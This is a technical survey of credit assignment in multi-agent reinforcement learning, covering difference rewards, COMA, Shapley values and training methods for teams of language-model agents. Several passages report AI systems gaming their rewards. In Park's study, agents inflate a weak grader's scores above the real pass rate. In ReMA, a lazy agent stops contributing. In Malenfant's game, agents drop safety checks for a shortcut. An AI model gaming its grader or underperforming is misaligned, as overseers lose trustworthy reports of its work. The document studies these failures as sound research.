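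The table shows the team's average result in a typical run, with attendance recorded in week 2,000.

| Each agent's reward | Team's result |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| Team's result | 6.01 |
| Equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |

With equal shares, each agent on a night with x agents receives e^(−x/6). The emptiest night always gives the largest share, so the agents spread out evenly, with about 24 on each night. The 24th agent lowers its night's value from 0.498 to 0.440, so its difference reward is −0.058, but it still receives a share of +0.018. Equal shares therefore reward agents for making the team's result worse, even though the shares add up exactly to that result.

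Agents trained on the team's result found the best plan, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. When only one night counted, they needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long. The experiment therefore shows both possible effects of changing a comparison. Switching between the team reward and the difference reward changes the amount of noise but not the behavior agents learn, while switching to equal shares changes the behavior.

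The method has also worked on a more practical problem, managing air traffic. *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) simulated agents that each set the spacing between airplanes passing a particular point. Personalized rewards reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with a shared reward.

### What to put in the agent's place

Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019) note in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* that any default works as long as it is independent of the action the agent selected. Suppose one agent in a delivery team can take a fast route, which brings the team's total to 10 parcels, or a slow one, which brings it to 8. If the agent stays at the depot, the total is 2. The agent's policy currently selects the fast route 90% of the time. The last two columns show the change in the fast route's logit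 at a learning rate of 1.

| Default | Amount subtracted | Credit, fast route | Credit, slow route | Average push | Standard deviation of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (team reward) | 0 | +10 | +8 | +0.18 | 2.46 |
| Doing nothing | 2 | +8 | +6 | +0.18 | 1.86 |
| Equal average of both routes | 9 | +1 | −1 | +0.18 | 0.24 |
| Agent's own policy | 9.8 | +0.2 | −1.8 | +0.18 | 0.48 |

The slow route gets positive credit compared with a default of doing nothing and negative credit compared with either average, but the average push is the same in every row.

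*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls a difference reward based on an average over actions the "aristocrat utility". The paper finds that this reward has the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any difference reward under some approximations, although a default of doing nothing is usually easier to compute. The best weights for the average depend on the learning method. In the delivery example, equal weights happen to produce less noise than the policy's own probabilities.

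Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use the agent's own policy as the default. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward Q(s, a) when the agents take the joint action a in state s. An agent's advantage is

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′ | h_i) · Q(s, (a′, a_−i))

The sum runs over every action a′ that agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed, and h_i is what agent i has observed and done so far. The critic estimates the values of all of an agent's actions in one pass, so the designer doesn't need to simulate the counterfactual or pick a default action by hand.

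This credit compares an agent's choice with its usual behavior, so it doesn't measure the value of having the agent on the team. If an indispensable agent always does its job, its action matches its policy's average and its credit is zero. That is harmless in training, where there is nothing left to correct, but it would mislead a developer who used the credits to decide which agents to keep. Comparing the team's results with and without the agent is better for that decision, but less informative about the particular action. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that in teams of language models, this comparison shifts the credit for all of an agent's possible messages at a given point by the same amount.

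### Learned and simulated counterfactuals

Foerster and colleagues trained teams of units for small battles in the video game StarCraft, with each unit's actions chosen separately. To isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, they replaced it with an estimate of the state's value, which is the same for every agent. COMA won more often than this version in all four scenarios, by 4 to 10 percentage points. With five marines on the team, for example, COMA won 81% of battles, compared with 71% for the other version.

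Later comparisons with exact difference rewards are less favorable to COMA. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) reports an experiment in which agents on a grid had to spread out over landmarks. COMA learned good policies with three agents but struggled with larger teams, while exact difference rewards worked at every team size tested. A version that learned to predict the rewards also struggled with larger teams.

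In the wildfire simulator, Moghaddasi could rerun any step without one agent's firefighting while keeping the random spread of the fire the same. The table shows the burn score, which averages how long each cell of the map burned, up to a cap. Lower scores are better.

| Training reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Difference reward from reruns | 20.9% |

The difference reward did better in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. It also beat a simpler individual reward that counted the cells an agent treated on or next to the fire. Credit from a COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward.

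The critics gave individual actions 9 to 42 times as much credit as reruns to the end of the episode indicated, even though the critics explained about 90% of the variance in the team's returns and so looked accurate by the usual test. The fire's random spread affects the return much more than one agent's action does, so a critic can predict returns well and still misjudge actions. A critic also trains only on the result of the action the agent took, not on results for the other 19 actions available at that moment.

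Exaggerated credit alone might only act like a higher learning rate. It is more worrying that the critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which have different abilities. Moghaddasi could not establish the correct ranking because even 256 reruns per action left too much noise. A wrong ranking would matter because COMA's guarantee only makes errors in the baseline harmless. COMA also takes the value of the chosen action from the critic, and an error there can change which action training favors.

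### Effects through teammates and over time

The difference reward can fail when teammates react to the agent. *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic* (Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer, 2025) describes a drone that can detect a target and a rover that cannot. The team's reward depends only on how close the rover gets to the target. If the designer deletes the drone from the record of an episode but keeps the rover's path, the team's reward doesn't change. The drone therefore gets a difference reward of zero whether it guides the rover well or badly.

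The proof does not cover this case because the drone's behavior affects the subtracted result by changing the path the rover takes. The rover reached the target when the trained drone could move, but stayed near its starting point when the researchers froze the drone and reran the episodes.

An indirect difference reward removes the agent together with the teammates it influenced, so a drone that influenced a rover gets credit for the rover's success. The designer then needs a rule for deciding who influenced whom. Earlier work used a distance threshold, and Gonzalez and colleagues propose measuring how much an agent's actions change its teammates' actions. The original theory already requires accounting for this influence, since Wolpert and colleagues prove alignment for a comparison that resets everything the agent's choice affects, including later events.

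Effects over time create a similar gap. Moghaddasi's training reward removes an agent's firefighting for only one step, and the next comparison starts from the fire left by the agent's earlier actions. Suppose a fire burns three new cells per step if nobody intervenes. An agent that puts it out immediately earns three points for the cells it saves and nothing afterwards. An agent that holds it to one new cell per step earns two points each time, so after three steps it has six points, although three cells have burned. Adding up one-step differences can therefore reward an agent for letting a problem continue. The lower burn scores suggest that this was not the main effect in Moghaddasi's experiments. COMA's formula avoids the problem in principle, because Q covers the rest of the episode and the current action cannot change the state in which the agent takes it.

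### Redundant and indispensable agents

The difference reward may not divide the team's result sensibly, even when it gives each agent the right incentive. Suppose two agents both act, the team earns 1, and the default is doing nothing.

| | Either agent alone suffices | The task needs both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Team's result if one agent acts | 1 | 0 |
| Difference reward for each agent | 0 | 1 |
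| Sum of difference rewards | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value for each agent | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first case, each agent gets zero credit because the other would have done the job. The zero is correct for either agent considered alone, but both receive it at once. If acting carries a small penalty, both may become less likely to act, and the job may go undone until one of them earns credit for it again. In the second case, each agent gets credit for the full result because the team would have failed without it.

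The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the result by adding agents one at a time and averaging each agent's contribution over all possible orders. If either agent suffices, the first to join contributes 1 and the second 0. If the task needs both, the first contributes 0 and the second 1. Each agent comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 in both cases. For n agents, the formula is

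φ_i = Σ |Z|! · (n − |Z| − 1)! / n! · [G(Z with i) − G(Z)]

The sum runs over every set Z of agents that excludes i, |Z| is the number of agents in Z, and G(Z) is the result when only the agents in Z act and the rest take their default actions. The agents' values always add up to the team's result minus the result when every agent takes its default action.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the result for every possible set of agents, which is 1,024 results for ten agents and more than a billion for thirty. Difference rewards require only 11 and 31. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) apply Shapley values to the successive actions of a single agent and avoid the full calculation by sampling which actions to replace. They prove that using these credits as the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

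That guarantee does not carry over to a team in which each agent maximizes its own Shapley value. Suppose the first agent can cooperate, which earns the team 1 if the second agent acts and 0 otherwise, or work alone, which earns 0.8 either way. The second agent acts but achieves nothing by itself. The first agent's Shapley value is 0.8 for working alone but only 0.5 for cooperating, because it adds nothing in the half of the orders that place it before its partner. It therefore works alone, and the team earns 0.8 instead of 1. With the difference reward, it would get 1 for cooperating and 0.8 for working alone, so it would cooperate. A single agent that collects the credits for all of its actions doesn't face this conflict, because the credits add up to the total.

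### Tasks that need several agents at once

Neither method helps agents discover a task that requires several of them. Zerbel and Tumer's *The Power of Suggestion* gives the example of a heavy table that takes three agents to lift. An agent that tries alone can't move it and gets no credit. Three agents would have to try at the same moment by chance before any of them could learn that lifting is useful.

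Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, address this by adding imaginary copies of the agent instead of removing it:

D++_i(n) = [G(with n copies of agent i added) − G(actual team)] / n

If lifting the table is worth 1 and only one agent is lifting, adding one copy of that agent changes nothing, but adding two completes the task, so the agent gets 1/2. If two agents are lifting, one copy is enough and each agent gets 1. Dividing by the number of copies, n, gives more credit when fewer partners are missing. Once three agents are lifting, more copies add nothing, so D++ is zero, while the ordinary difference reward is 1. The method therefore uses whichever of the two is larger.

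Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ on 12 simulated robots exploring 10 sites. An observation counted only if three robots made it together, or six in a harder version. D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference reward.

The extra credit weakens the link to the team's actual result, because the first term in D++ depends on the agent's action and is calculated for a team that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent at the table could instead do a job worth 0.3 on its own. D++ gives it 0.5 for lifting alone, so training favors the table even if no teammate ever comes. Zerbel and Tumer let a supervisor correct this by suggesting imaginary partners that do nothing, which removes the credit for a task unlikely to attract enough agents.

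Imagining extra copies of an agent also fails in mixed teams. If a site needs a drone, a rover and a boat, no number of extra drones will complete the task. Dixit and colleagues let agents learn which types of partner to imagine, and this outperformed choosing types at random by more than 40%.

### Rewards that would have come anyway

The same comparison applies to a single agent whose environment sometimes produces rewards without its help. In 2023, Meulemans and colleagues introduced counterfactual contribution analysis, which weights each later reward by how much an action changed the chance of receiving it:

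contribution = P(reward | s, a) / P(reward | s) − 1

The denominator is the chance of the reward when the agent follows its usual policy from state s, so the policy again serves as the default. On the mild evening when the room would have stayed near 70°F anyway, both probabilities are 1, so turning on the heater contributes zero. Now suppose the evening is cold, the room stays warm only with heating, and the policy turns the heater on half the time. Turning the heater on then has a contribution of 1/0.5 − 1 = +1, and leaving it off has a contribution of 0/0.5 − 1 = −1.

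The agent can estimate these numbers without rerunning the evening. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the probability that the agent took the action, given that the reward came, divided by the policy's ordinary probability of taking it. A network can learn the first probability from past episodes. With exact probabilities, ignoring rewards that the action did not affect only reduces noise, because their effects would have canceled on average. But errors in the network's estimates of which actions led to a reward can reinforce the wrong actions, as errors in COMA's critic can.

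## Assigning credit in teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents often work in teams. For example, one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third checks the result. They influence each other through the text they pass on. Training usually gives every message in an attempt the same advantage. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cataloged 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 and found only one that explicitly compares a single message with a counterfactual to estimate what the message contributed. Research on credit also uses smaller teams than deployed systems do. Most experiments train two to four agents, while Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents for its Kimi K2.6.

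### Agents that stop contributing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a method that trains two agents to solve math problems together. A meta-thinking agent breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both run on the same network with different instructions. ReMA uses a version of GRPO designed for multi-turn conversations.

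With Qwen2.5-7B, the reasoning agent became lazy, often leaving its reply blank or merely summarizing its partner's message. To measure influence, the researchers hid a message from the model and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell toward zero while its partner's grew. The trained pair solved 74.4% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 75.0% for the untrained pair. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised this to 75.6%.

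Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a term in the training objective that divides each turn's update by the number of turns, T. Suppose two attempts succeed with an advantage of +1, one after two turns and the other after four. Each turn of the short attempt then gets +0.5 and each turn of the long one +0.25, so training favors replies that end the conversation sooner. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns than the others.

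This explanation is incomplete, because the division also weakens penalties, just as GRPO's division by answer length does. If both attempts fail, training suppresses the short one more. The paper states the opposite for this case, which contradicts its theorem. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average at the first turn. The division favors shorter endings in attempts that are going well, where most continuations earn positive credit, but longer endings in attempts that are going badly.

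The researchers' fix, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by T and adds two rewards. The first is for influence, averaged over similar messages from other attempts. The second is for restarts, in which the reasoning agent uses a new command to discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns the reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table shows average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

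| Model | Single agent, GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Under Dr. MAMR, the reasoning agent's influence rose during training. Each part of the remedy seems to help. The 7B pair's accuracy on OlympiadBench was 52.3% with the full remedy, 50.6% without restarts, 47.9% with the division restored, and 45.3% without the influence reward.

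But a message can influence the next agent without being useful, since a misleading message also changes what that agent writes. The influence reward is added whether or not the final answer is correct, so it changes the objective instead of only reducing noise. The higher accuracy suggests that this did little harm here.

### One baseline for agents with different roles

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, examine the baseline that agents share. In their search team, a verifier decides whether the evidence is sufficient, calls a search agent if it isn't, and finally calls an answer agent. The search agent takes part in only some attempts, and the average reward in those attempts can differ from the group mean. Apart from a correction that they found to be small, the mean squared size of agent k's updates is multiplied by

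(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

Here μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and μ_k and σ_k are the same quantities calculated over agent k's own messages.

Suppose that in four attempts out of five, the verifier skips the search and the team answers correctly. In the fifth, the verifier calls the search agent once and the team answers wrongly. The group's mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the search agent's only message gets an advantage of −2. The search agent's own mean reward and standard deviation are both 0, which makes the factor 0.64/0.16 = 4.

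Dr. MAS instead normalizes each agent's advantages with that agent's own mean and standard deviation. In the example, the search agent's message gets neither positive nor negative credit, because the group contains no other search to compare it with. The verifier acts in all five attempts, so it still gets negative credit for calling the search agent. Comparing attempts only with others that made the same number of searches would remove that credit.

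The shared mean barely depends on what the search agent writes, so it should mostly add noise. The formula also can't fully explain the large spikes in update size that Feng and colleagues recorded, because the factor never exceeds 4 with pass/fail rewards and the groups of five they used for search.

The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Agents' networks | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
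|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Shared | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| | Separate | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| | Separate | 28.0% | 43.8% |

In the 7B run with separate networks, the team trained with GRPO stopped calling the search agent altogether, possibly because noisy updates made the search agent useless and the verifier then learned to avoid it. This one run accounts for most of the average gain. Dr. MAS gained about 1 to 2.4 points in the other three settings, and 2.2 to 4.5 points in a math team with a solver and a verifier. A single 7B agent trained with GRPO reached 42.1% on the search task, only 1.7 points below the best team.

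Feng and colleagues separated the effects of the mean and the spread in the setting where GRPO had failed.

| | Shared standard deviation | Agent's own standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mean | 28.0% | 42.9% |
| Agent's own mean | 39.1% | 43.8% |

Either change recovers most of the loss, but using the agent's own standard deviation helps more. The researchers suggest that agents differ more in the spread of their advantages than in the average. The ablation starts from a failed run, so it mainly shows what prevents the failure, and a healthy run might respond differently.

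### Removing an agent

Neither remedy measures whether an agent improved the team's result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward to a team of two. A Thinker writes out its reasoning about a math problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the result when the Solver works alone. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets +1 when the team solves a problem the Solver would have failed alone, −1 when the team fails one the Solver would have solved alone, and 0 otherwise. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with its solo result.

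As with other difference rewards, subtracting the solo result leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged. Li and colleagues show that the subtraction reduces noise if the solo result is a better baseline than zero. But GRPO already subtracts the group mean. If all attempts at a problem share one solo result, subtracting the mean cancels it. If each attempt has its own, the solo results add noise. For example, if the team is right 60% of the time and the Solver alone is right 50% of the time, the variance of the Thinker's reward rises from 0.24 to 0.49. Any benefit over GRPO with a shared reward is therefore more likely to come from the Solver's different reward, or from the shaping and normalization the method applies afterwards.

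They trained four models on 7,500 math problems with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Model | MATH500: shared reward | MATH500: removal | AMC23: shared reward | AMC23: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

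Across five benchmarks, removal did better than the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights and clips whole answers instead of tokens, removal did better in 7 of 15 and worse in 5. These are single runs, and removal also used more computation. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so its large swings in both directions are weak evidence. Removing the Thinker at test time lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models tested, so the Solver was using the Thinker's messages.

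### A shared reward does better in radiology

In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) found that assigning credit by removal did worse than a shared reward. Three agents describe the left, right and central regions of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines their notes into a report. Each starts from the medical model MedGemma-4B and has its own parameters. The reward measures how closely the report matches a radiologist's in findings and wording.

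In the main version, all four agents get this reward. In the alternative, the integrating agent writes a second report without one region's notes, and the agent for that region gets the difference between the two scores. The integrating agent gets the full reward. The table shows three measures of clinical accuracy on the MIMIC-CXR dataset. CheXbert checks for common findings, RadGraph also checks how findings relate to parts of the body, and GREEN is a language model's assessment.

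| Training | CheXbert | RadGraph | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without training | 0.309 | 0.106 | 0.344 |
| Single agent | 0.502 | 0.299 | 0.377 |
| Team, credit by removal | 0.518 | 0.292 | 0.369 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.398 |

On a second dataset, IU X-ray, the shared reward also did better on all three measures, and the team trained with removal did worse than the single agent.

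The shared reward did not make these agents lazy. When accuracy was measured separately for each side of the chest, the left agent's notes scored 0.214 for the left side and 0.011 for the right, while the right agent's scored 0.257 for the right and 0.001 for the left. Each agent writes only once per report, so none can gain by ending a conversation early.

Baba and colleagues attribute the problem to unfamiliar input. The integrating agent normally receives notes on all three regions, so when one set is missing, the quality of its report depends partly on how well it handles the omission. The difference between the reports written with and without that set therefore reflects both the value of the notes and the agent's ability to work without them.

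### Replaying the team from a recorded point

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues make the same objection to removal and work out its consequences. Suppose a Thinker's two plans lead to success 70% and 60% of the time. A Solver used to working alone would succeed 50% of the time, but this Solver has always received a plan and succeeds only 20% of the time when the message is blank. The plans therefore get credits of +0.5 and +0.4 instead of +0.2 and +0.1.

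Both plans' credits are too high by 0.3, but they still differ by 0.1, so training favors the same plan. The unfamiliar input does distort comparisons between agents, or between points in an attempt, because the error varies across agents and points.

By this argument, the unfamiliar input alone does not fully explain the radiology result. Noise may also have contributed, because the second report can vary by chance. If one region's notes usually make little difference, dividing by the spread of scores magnifies that variation. In the wildfire simulator, where removal did better than a shared reward, Moghaddasi kept the fire's random spread the same in both runs.

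Chen and colleagues' method, C3, compares a message with alternatives from the same agent instead of with a blank message. It returns to a recorded point in an attempt, samples several alternative messages from that agent, and lets the rest of the team finish from each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average for the other alternatives. This credit is correct on average if the record contains everything that affects the later agents, including tool results, memory and decisions about who acts next.

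One test compared C3's ranking of alternative messages with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations per message. With four continuations, C3's rank correlation with the reference was 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two independent reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same data as C3 reached 0.29, and it still scored below C3 when given two to four times as much data.

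They then trained a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which writes the solution, both starting from Qwen3-4B. The table shows averages over five training runs with answers limited to 512 tokens.

| Source of credit | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 69.3% | 3.3% | 92.9% |
| One score for the whole attempt | 74.5% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| Replay (C3) | 82.8% | 8.0% | 93.4% |

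All three methods used eight runs per problem. C3 sampled two plans and four solutions for each plan, so it generated 10 messages instead of the 16 that eight full runs need. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, C3's advantage was smaller. It raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.26 points over the starting model, compared with 1.17 for the critic. Some of the large gain on MATH500 may therefore reflect learning to fit solutions into 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues did not train a team with credit by removal, so the experiment doesn't show that replay is better than removal.

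Replay also becomes less informative in longer chains. The researchers split the continuations from a team's first message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The main reason is that the first message made little difference to the final result in the longest chain, so there was almost nothing to rank.

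### Teams graded by a weaker model

In all of these experiments, the reward comes from a known correct answer or a reference report. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Park, tested credit rules with a grader that is easy to fool. Three agents based on Llama 3.1 8B discuss a programming task and submit code. A weaker 3B model reads the discussion and the code and gives a score without seeing the test results. Its average score was 0.61 for code that failed the tests and 0.73 for code that passed.

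Park compared three rules: the same score for every agent, a separate grade for each agent, and marginal credit, which is the change in the score when the agent's contribution is resampled. The table shows averages over five training runs on 50 new tasks. The gap is the grader's score minus the share of tasks where the code passed.

| Training | Grader's score | Passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
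| Team, shared score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Team, grade per agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Team, marginal credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Park concludes that marginal credit reduces gaming of the grader and that grades for individual agents increase it. The results support the first conclusion for this pair of models. The second has weaker support, because individual grades ended with the same gap as the shared score and the single agent's gap has a standard error of 0.08.

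It is also unclear why marginal credit helped. An ordinary difference reward based on the grader's score still rewards an agent for anything that raises that score, including persuasive but wrong code. But the method, as Park describes it, multiplies each agent's marginal effect by the attempt's group advantage, so an agent that lowers the score by 0.2 in an attempt with an advantage of −1 would get a credit of +0.2. This rule has a different objective from a difference reward, so the result is little evidence about difference rewards in general.

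### Success without helping

Even an accurate measure of the team's result can reward a rule that later fails. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), two agents each choose from their own set of options. The options' values are visible, but one option in each set is secretly unsafe. An agent can give up its own reward and pay to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe, then post a warning. Malenfant used an optimizer that rewrites the agents' instructions without changing their networks. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, optimizing an overall score based mostly on the team's success raised the success rate from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

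The agents had misgeneralized by relying on a shortcut, which worked because the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed which options were unsafe but kept the instructions the same, success fell to 12.5% in one version and 0% in another.

Malenfant's alternative compares complete runs with and without buying information, on pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based only on the visible values can succeed in both. Agents optimized this way kept buying information in all three versions of the game, although the smaller open models often failed to act on the warnings. This result depends on the paired cases. On the original cases, an agent whose partner already knew the shortcut would get negative credit for buying information, because it would cost something and add nothing to the team's result.

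## When one answer's reward depends on the others

In a GRPO group, unlike in a team of agents, the model writes each answer without seeing the others, but one answer's reward can still depend on the rest. Developers use such rewards when they care about a set of answers rather than a single one, for example when they want variety. Models oftenlack it without such training. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4o 100 times to select a country from a list, and it chose Japan 75% of the time. Training for quality alone can narrow a model's answers further. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, started with a model that wrote math solutions in five languages about equally often. After they trained it only for correctness, it wrote mostly in Chinese for one set of problems and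 mostly in Spanish for another.

Several methods therefore add a reward for variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply an answer's quality score by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. *Creative Priming* (2026) similarly multiplies quality by distance. Anschel and colleagues penalize answers that occur frequently in the group. Other methods reward a group for matching a target distribution or for its best answer.

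### The effect on the other answers

With ordinary rewards, the other answers' scores don't depend on the answer being judged, so their mean is a neutral baseline. But if the other answers get a bonus for differing from the answer being judged, that answer changes their rewards and therefore its own baseline, so the proof that the baseline is neutral no longer applies.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive what happens to the average update. In a group of K answers, let own(y) be the reward that answer y earns on average, and ext(y) the average total reward of the other K − 1 answers when y is in the group. They call ext(y) the externality. If the developer wants the highest mean reward for the group, the correct credit for y is

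own(y) + ext(y)

With the leave-one-out baseline, the average credit is instead

own(y) − ext(y) / (K − 1)

GRPO's undivided advantage is a constant fraction of this. Both methods therefore weight an answer's effect on the rest of its group by −1/(K − 1) instead of +1, so an answer loses credit when it raises the others' rewards. Gao and colleagues compare this to a zero-sum tournament, in which a player gains only by beating the others. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every answer, so it has no effect.

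### What remains of a diversity bonus

Suppose an answer's reward is its quality plus λ times its average distance from the other answers. Let Φ(y) be the average distance between y and another answer from the same policy. The answer's own bonus is then λΦ(y) on average. The bonus of each other answer includes its distance to y with a weight of 1/(K − 1), so together the K − 1 others also gain λΦ(y). The correct credit for being different is therefore 2λΦ(y), but GRPO gives

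λΦ(y) · (1 − 1/(K − 1)) = λΦ(y) · (K − 2)/(K − 1)

For a group of K answers, the remaining share of the correct weight is (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)). This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it approaches 1/2 as groups grow. With a baseline that does not depend on the group, such as an average from other prompts, the share is exactly 1/2.

With two answers, the bonus disappears. Suppose both have a quality of 0.8 and each earns 0.8 · (1 + 2d), where d is the distance between them.

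| | Different answers (d = 1) | Identical answers (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each answer | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Group mean | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| GRPO advantage for each answer | 0 | 0 |

The pair of different answers earns three times as much as the other pair, but neither pair produces an update. If the qualities differ, the better answer gets an advantage of half the quality gap times (1 + 2d). The method then favors the better answer most strongly in the pairs that differ most, and a larger bonus makes this worse. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because with two answers it leaves only the sign of the reward difference.

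### Crediting the change in the group's mean

The correct credit includes the whole group's reward, so Gao and colleagues start from that total and subtract a baseline that the judged answer cannot affect. They remove the answer, recompute the others' rewards as if they were the whole group, and set

advantage = K · (group's mean reward − mean reward without the answer)

This method, Team-GRPO, is a difference reward in which the team is the group of answers and the default is to leave the answer out. The subtracted term, the group's reward without that answer, does not depend on the answer, so the neutrality proof applies again. No answer was written in response to another, so removing one doesn't create unfamiliar input the way removing a message from a team can.

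Suppose three of four answers are copies of A, which has quality 1, and the fourth is B, which has quality 0.5. Each answer's reward is its quality plus 0.5 times the share of the other answers that differ from it. The group's mean reward is 1.125.

| | Each copy of A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.167 | 1.000 |
| GRPO advantage | +0.042 | −0.125 |
| Mean reward without this answer | 1.167 | 1.000 |
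| Team-GRPO advantage | −0.167 | +0.500 |

B raises the group's mean reward from 1.000 to 1.125, but GRPO makes B less likely because B's own reward is below the mean. If A and B are the only possible answers, the group's expected reward is highest when the policy gives A 75% of the time. Under GRPO with groups of four, the policy ends up always giving A.

A group of two needs a different baseline, because removing one answer leaves the other with nothing to measure its distance from. Gao and colleagues use the other answer and the rest of the batch to estimate the expected total reward. In the earlier example, if answers of the same quality are 0.5 apart on average, the expected total is 3.2. The different answers then each get 4.8 − 3.2 = +1.6, and the identical ones each get 1.6 − 3.2 = −1.6.

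### Predicted and actual policies

To test the theory, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options by replying with a letter, so they could read the policy's probabilities directly. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each answer's bonus was the share of the other answers that differed from it. The table shows the probability of each option, from best to worst.

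| Method | Group size | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 87.5%, 12.5%, 0%, 0% | 87.8%, 12.2%, 0%, 0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 79.2%, 20.8%, 0%, 0% | 79.7%, 20.3%, 0%, 0% |
| Baseline independent of the group | 4 | 75.0%, 25.0%, 0%, 0% | 75.0%, 24.8%, 0.2%, 0% |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 53.7%, 28.7%, 13.8%, 3.7% | 53.2%, 28.8%, 13.6%, 4.5% |

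In each of the 12 runs with an exact theoretical prediction, the four probabilities differed from the prediction by at most 1.8 percentage points in total. GRPO's narrow policies are therefore the endpoint of its updates, and longer training would not widen them.

### Matching human opinions

GlobalOpinionQA records how people in many countries answered survey questions. Gao and colleagues trained the same model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, with the aim of reproducing that country's distribution of answers. An answer's reward was

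2 · t(y) − share of the other answers that are the same

where t(y) is the share of respondents who chose y. If the policy gives y with probability π(y), repetition costs the answer π(y) on average and costs the others another π(y) in total. The correct credit is therefore 2t(y) − 2π(y), which is zero for every answer when the policy matches the survey. In groups of two, GRPO cancels the penalty for repetition and leaves 2t(y), so the most popular answer always wins.

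The table shows the squared distance from the human distribution on 510 questions not used in training. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

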